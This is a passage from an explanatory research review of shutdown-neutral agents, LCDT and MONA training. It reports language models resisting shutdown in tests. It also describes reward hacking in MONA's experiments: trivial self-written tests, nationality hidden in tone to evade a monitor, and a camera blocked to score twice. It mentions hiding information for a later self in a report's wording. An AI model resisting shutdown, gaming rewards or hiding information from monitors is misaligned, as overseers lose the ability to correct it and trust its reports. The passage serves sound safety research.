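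The problem resembles the one with the supervisor's mood. The agent's action affects how long it runs, so if it compares its options separately for each length, a long run can be evidence of different things depending on the action. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists shutdown and keeps running takes this as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 more paperclips instead of 2. If shutdown comes late, resisting is then worth 10 and allowing it is worth 3, so neutrality no longer rules out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. A feeble attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

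A neutral agent might also prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the stop button because the site is convenient. Thornley recommends giving people several ways to shut it down, since it is unlikely to block all of them by chance. He is also less worried than Holtman about helpers, because the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. A helper with different preferences would probably need its own training. People would be more likely to notice that training, especially since a neutral agent would not give up anything to delay shutdown by hiding it.

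To train such agents, Thornley and his co-authors reduce an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing between lengths at random. Thornley reports that this worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents. The argument that an agent choosing at random is neutral also relies on the agent being competent in several other respects, and small agents in simple environments are a weak test of those assumptions.

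### Replies and tests on language models

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much of this is necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. He thinks the natural explanation is that the dog's preferences depend on whether he has asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

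However, such an agent's behaviour before the request still depends on how it predicts its own actions. If it foresees that it will obey, and it would rather keep working, it may have a reason to prevent people from asking. The dog could run off before its owner noticed the food. To prevent this, a designer would need to make the agent ignore its influence on the request, or make it dislike interfering regardless of the consequences. Thorstad points out that Thornley's proof that agents generally try to influence their stop buttons assumes they lack this dislike and care only about what happens afterwards.

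Thorstad also reviews tests on language models. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

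These results show that a model can resist shutdown without training aimed at self-preservation, but they don't explain why. The models were told to finish a task, and the shutdown interrupted it. Thorstad cites a test by a Google DeepMind team in which three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how the models could shut themselves down. He concludes that the evidence for resistance is weak when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. His conclusion is reasonable for these tests, but a model that obeys clear instructions in a harmless exercise might still resist when it has more to gain.

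*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more flexible test that inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent at work. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check that the request comes from its trusted operator. Testers can move the request to compare the agent's responses at earlier and later points in the same recording. They can also distinguish refusal from doubt about who is asking, which the maths test could not do.

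## What the restriction costs in performance

An agent that plans as if it cannot influence people loses honest uses of influence as well as dishonest ones. Shimi and Hubinger's own example is that an LCDT agent could not ask a person to open a door. Suppose getting through the door is worth 1 point. A person nearby opens it with probability 0.95 if asked and 0.05 otherwise, and asking loses 0.01 points because it takes time. The agent could also break the door down, which always works but loses 0.5 points.

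A CDT agent asks for help, because asking is worth 0.94 points, breaking the door 0.5 and waiting 0.05. An LCDT agent has to assume the same chance of help whatever it does. Help comes with probability 0.95 if the agent asks and 0.05 if it doesn't, so if its prior over its own actions gives asking a probability of 0.1, the assumed chance of help is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. Waiting is then worth 0.14, asking 0.13 and breaking the door 0.5, so the agent breaks the door. If the prior gave asking a probability above one half, the agent would wait silently, even though help then comes only 5% of the time. The restriction can therefore make an agent less useful and can also lead it to choose a more destructive method that needs nobody's help.

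### Rewards from people and rewards from sensors

Holtman wanted to test LCDT on a standard machine learning problem, in which an agent takes many actions and tries to maximize its total reward over time. In one of the two cases he discussed in his comment under the post, a person in the agent's environment gives the reward directly. The LCDT agent then expects the same reward from every course of action, so acting at random looks as good as anything else. Holtman concluded that such an agent would not respond to its reward at all and would be useless as an economic tool.

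In the other case, a sensor measures the reward and ordinary software processes the signal. Neither is an agent, so LCDT cuts no links between the action and the reward, and Holtman thought an LCDT agent might perform very well. If there are bystanders, the agent also has less reason to trick them into helping, because it can no longer predict how its actions would change what they do.

In Shimi and Hubinger's approval tests, the LCDT agent is also indifferent between answers when a human scores them, but when no human is involved in the scoring, it picks the approved answer, as CDT does.

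A designer could use this difference by training a program to predict the supervisor's verdicts and letting it give the reward. The assistant would then have a reason to write good reports again, but also to exploit the program's mistakes. LCDT would not prevent this exploitation unless someone marked the program as an agent.

Even with a sensor, ignoring bystanders reduces performance. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points when a scale registers a parcel, and it can sound a horn to make workers step aside. The robot plans as if workers step aside equally often with or without the horn. Since the horn uses a little power, the robot never sounds it.

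The robot also needs many moves to carry a parcel to the scale, and its later self decides every move after the first. Holtman remarked elsewhere that LCDT leaves an agent with "a hugely impaired planning ability" on many-step problems, and that the damage depends partly on the prior. If the robot expects its later moves to be random, it has little reason to pick up the parcel. His favourable verdict on sensors therefore holds for short tasks, or for a prior under which the later self continues the task.

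### Harm that passes through other people's decisions

An LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere, so Collman expected it to behave unacceptably with almost any goal in almost any setting where its actions could have bad side effects on people.

Adding the harm to the agent's utility function doesn't solve this. Suppose the warehouse robot can save 0.1 points of power by taking a noisy short cut past an office, but the noise makes the staff go home early and leave 50 points' worth of work undone. The designer has included the staff's work in the robot's utility function, so a CDT robot takes the quiet route. The LCDT robot still takes the short cut, because the loss depends on the staff's decision to leave, and the robot has to expect the same decision whichever way it goes.

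Hubinger's first answer to Collman is that developers would see such faults in training and correct them. This addresses the worry that the agent might hide its faults, but developers can see a fault only if training gives the agent an opportunity to commit it. If the robot trains at night, it takes its short cut past an empty office and nobody notices a problem. When it takes the same short cut during the day, the consequences are different, even though it has not deceived anyone and still chooses by the same rule.

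The fault is also awkward to correct. The developers can penalise noise, because noise is not a decision, but they can't make the robot care about driving the staff away. They would have to find each harmful action and penalise it separately. Shimi and Hubinger wanted to avoid this kind of repair, warning that people who fix bad behaviours one at a time will be left with the ones too complex for them to imagine.

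### Imitating a trusted system

Hubinger's other answer was that the agent should imitate HCH, an imagined person who can consult simulated people, instead of pursuing goals in the world.

In the simplest of Shimi and Hubinger's imitation tests, a human chooses action a with probability 1/4 and action b with probability 3/4, and the agent earns 1 point for making the same choice. The human's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, so there is no causal link between them for LCDT to cut. The agent chooses b and earns 0.75 points on average, the highest average possible with that information. The same reasoning applies if the agent must match HCH's answer instead of a single person's.

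Hubinger argued that an agent with this job can't make the small gains elsewhere that Collman described. Its utility depends only on how closely its action matches HCH's, so it gains nothing by deleting itself to free disk space unless HCH would do the same. It can still work out the most efficient way to run the simulation. A CDT agent with this job might change its model of HCH to make the answers easier to match, but an LCDT agent sees no benefit in doing so because it has to treat the simulated people's decisions as fixed.

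The argument works if answering is the only thing the agent can do. But an agent that chooses how to run a simulation may also choose how much memory to use. Suppose more memory would raise its chance of matching HCH from 75% to 76%, and it can get that memory by deleting a colleague's files. Its utility function counts only matches, so it deletes the files. To prevent this, the designers would have to confine the agent so that it could affect only its answer and its own fixed supply of memory.

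An imitator is also only as good as the system it imitates. Shimi accepted that an imitator's answers could be deceptive if the simulated system was deceptive. Holtman worried about errors in the model of the people, which HCH might amplify because each simulated person relies on others. For example, if an answer is right only when all 100 simulated people are right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the answer is right only about 37% of the time. Collman replied that if the model could estimate its own limits, it might become less certain instead of more wrong.

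Collman also saw a conflict within the proposal. The designers want the LCDT agent to avoid creating simulated agents, which would spoil its forecasts of its own adjustments, but an agent that ignores its influence on others has no reason to avoid creating them. Imitation answers the objection about side effects only when the program is confined and has a good target, and it leaves out the planning tasks for which a designer would want a prior over the agent's own actions.

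### Giving the true response some weight

A designer might hope to recover some useful influence by cutting the link only partly. Shimi and Hubinger's LCDT[N] varied how many decisions an influence could pass through. Another possible setting is how much an influence counts. Let w be the weight the planning world gives to the true response, and 1 − w the weight it gives to the fixed distribution. The probability of a later decision D after action a is then:

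P_w(D if a) = w × P(D if a) + (1 − w) × P′(D)

At w = 0 the agent follows LCDT, and at w = 1 it follows CDT.

In the message example, flattery raises the true probability of approval by 0.4 and lowers the assistant's score by 0.1 points. With weight w, the estimated increase in probability is 0.4w, so flattery has the higher estimated score when w is above 0.25.

In the field example, planting loses 1 point and a harvest yields 3. The later self always harvests a planted field, so the true probability of harvesting is 1. If harvesting has a probability of 0.1 under the fixed distribution, it has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9w in the planning world. Planting is worth 3 × (0.1 + 0.9w) − 1 = 2.7w − 0.7, which is positive only when w is above about 0.26.

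| Weight w | Gain from flattery | Value of planting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Neither |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.16 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | Both |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | Both |

No value of w makes the agent plant without also making it flatter, and between 0.25 and 0.26 it flatters without planting. This result depends on the numbers chosen. With a less pessimistic prior that fixed the probability of harvesting at 0.2, the agent would plant at any w above 0.17, so a designer could choose w = 0.2 and get the crop without the flattery. In this example, a suitable w exists whenever the fixed probability is above one in nine.

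Even then, the setting protects people only against manipulation that loses a lot relative to what it gains. The threshold of 0.25 is the loss from flattery divided by its gain, 0.1/0.4. If the assistant learns to flatter at a loss of only 0.02 points, the threshold falls to 0.05. If approval becomes worth 10 points instead of 1 and flattery still loses 0.1, it falls to 0.025. A weight that is safe for one assistant may therefore be unsafe for another that flatters more skillfully or has more to gain. With w = 0, the agent never accepts a loss to gain this kind of influence.

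A designer could instead give other people's decisions a weight of 0 and the later self's decisions a weight of 1. The agent then sends the plain message and plants the field, earning the full 2 points. The designer must also prevent people in the planning world from responding to the later self, because otherwise the agent could arrange for its later self to flatter them.

However, an LCDT agent sees no point in rewriting its own program because the link to its later self is cut. With a weight of 1, the agent may rewrite itself whenever the new program would earn more. It could also pass its later self information that its overseers have forbidden it to use, for example by hiding a note in the wording of a report. This works without manipulating anyone, since the agent that writes the note and the agent that reads it both gain.

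### Judging each step by its expected usefulness

Most of the measured evidence on this trade-off comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a related training method that Lindner discussed with Filan. The results show what can happen when designers stop an agent from planning towards later rewards and supply the foresight in another way. They don't test LCDT's prior, because MONA changes the reward that an agent learns from and doesn't cut links in a planning world or use an own-action prior.

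Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA uses a different sum:

Score(a) = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. It may come from a person, another program or a rule, but it must not depend on what happens after the action.

In the field example, planting has an immediate reward of −1. If the overseer expects the crop to be worth 3 points and gives that much approval, planting scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the agent plants. The agent doesn't have to predict its own later actions, because the overseer has already predicted them.

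MONA doesn't stop the agent from preferring the flattering message. The supervisor's approval is the reward for the same step, so flattery still scores 0.8 and the plain message 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They use the path criterion from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the current ones, including the supervisor's approval.

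The two methods therefore remove different things. Suppose a third option is to flatter the supervisor on Monday, purely so that she will accept a proposal on Tuesday:

| Method | Flatters for immediate approval | Plants the field | Flatters on Monday to gain on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LCDT, expecting a harvest with probability 0.1 | No | No | No |
| MONA, with an overseer who values crops and disapproves of flattery | Yes | Yes | No |

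MONA works against multi-step reward hacking, and Farquhar and colleagues hope that the remaining single-step tricks are easier for people to detect.

### What MONA changed in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards at each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited early steps with later rewards.

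In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The code's score, between 0 and 1, was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. Training used 649 problems, and evaluation used another 500.

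After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that made the second step trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The agent scored highly on its own tests but badly on a separate set. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but, on average over ten runs, did better on the separate tests.

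The researchers made the starting point somewhat artificial by telling both agents to act as "a bad programmer", because the model was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think this instruction affected what the agents explored and learned.

The loan task tests whether an agent will hide information for its later self. The agent first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the correct decision is to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Income and expenses indicate the correct decision only 70% of the time.

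A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Without using nationality, an agent can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so it was still using nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone, for example by dwelling on missing information. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

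At first, the ordinary agent wrote summaries that would sway almost any reader, including an untrained copy of the model. Later it developed a code that its own second step could read better than the untrained copy. The monitor may not have caused this secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training.

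The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to push in just one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice.

The researchers also released data from versions of this task that used neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates in those data:

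| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Without the small penalty for each step, these rates give the ordinary agent about 1.9 points per episode and the MONA agent about 1.0, so MONA loses nearly half by its own reward. But under the designers' ideal reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, the ordinary agent averages only about 0.08 points and the MONA agent still averages 1.0. Whether MONA performs worse, and by how much, therefore depends on which reward one uses.

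Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch took to learn the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for blocking the camera, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering how to do it.

An LCDT agent might behave quite differently in these environments. In the loan task, the summary affects the final reward only through the later self's decision, so an LCDT agent would have no reason to hide nationality in it. In the programming task, the tests also affect the score directly. Suppose the later self writes correct code 70% of the time, whatever the tests are. Thorough tests then give a 70% chance of success, while tests that any code would pass give 100%, so the LCDT agent would still write easy tests. In Camera Dropbox, its choice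 would depend on the prior, as in the field example. It would block the camera if it were confident enough that its later self would push both boxes.

### Where the foresight comes from

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a policy that does the task as intended. They set approval equal to the reward that policy would still collect from each position, then added increasing amounts of random noise to represent a less reliable overseer.

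The experiments also varied the agent's horizon, which is how many steps of later reward it could take into account. With a very short horizon and noisy approval, the agent often failed the task. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera. At intermediate horizons, it behaved as intended, and some horizon gave good results even when approval was very noisy. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it was better at avoiding blocking the camera than an agent with very noisy approval.

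The horizon is therefore a setting like w, but a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The shorter-sighted agent happens to take the better path because that path looks better at first. A short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent could take the first step of a harmful plan by chance and then find the rest within its horizon.

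Good approval can in principle remove the performance loss completely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly states how well the best possible policy would do from the next position, the MONA agent acts optimally. If the approval is based on a human expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best current action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. This is an advantage over pure imitation, which can't make even this one-step improvement on the expert.

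But the approval must not depend on the action's effects. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model and used the copy's decision as the approval, so the approval depended on how the summary affected the copy. The agent learned to sway the copy through its tone, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

An overseer could estimate how useful an action will be by predicting it directly, commissioning a research team, or running a prediction market, in which traders bet on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect the overseer's own prediction to be best in many cases. In a prediction market, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it was valuable.

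This also limits how good a MONA agent can become. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so the unexpected strategy was a good one. When a task's reward is faulty, people may not be able to tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or harmful, and MONA gives up both.

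Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend accepting this loss of performance in the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They wanted to study the method before more capable systems needed it. One critic in an online discussion doubted that the need would arise soon. He guessed that the systems companies use to speed up safety research would not have undetectable long-term reward hacking, so he thought the companies should put the effort into other precautions.

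A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary learning produced no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers had expected ordinary learning to make the agents collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes signalled their limits through the size of their bids, but always went back to competing. MONA agents competed too.

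### Replacing perfect approval with a learned judge

The approval behind the 99.9% success rate came from a policy that already solved the task, which real overseers would not have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of the trick. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

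In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run used 512 training examples for the classifiers and 1,536 training steps for the agent. The original experiments used about a million steps, so longer training might have improved the agent's performance or led it to block the camera again.

Heath cautions that most configurations had only one run and that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two.
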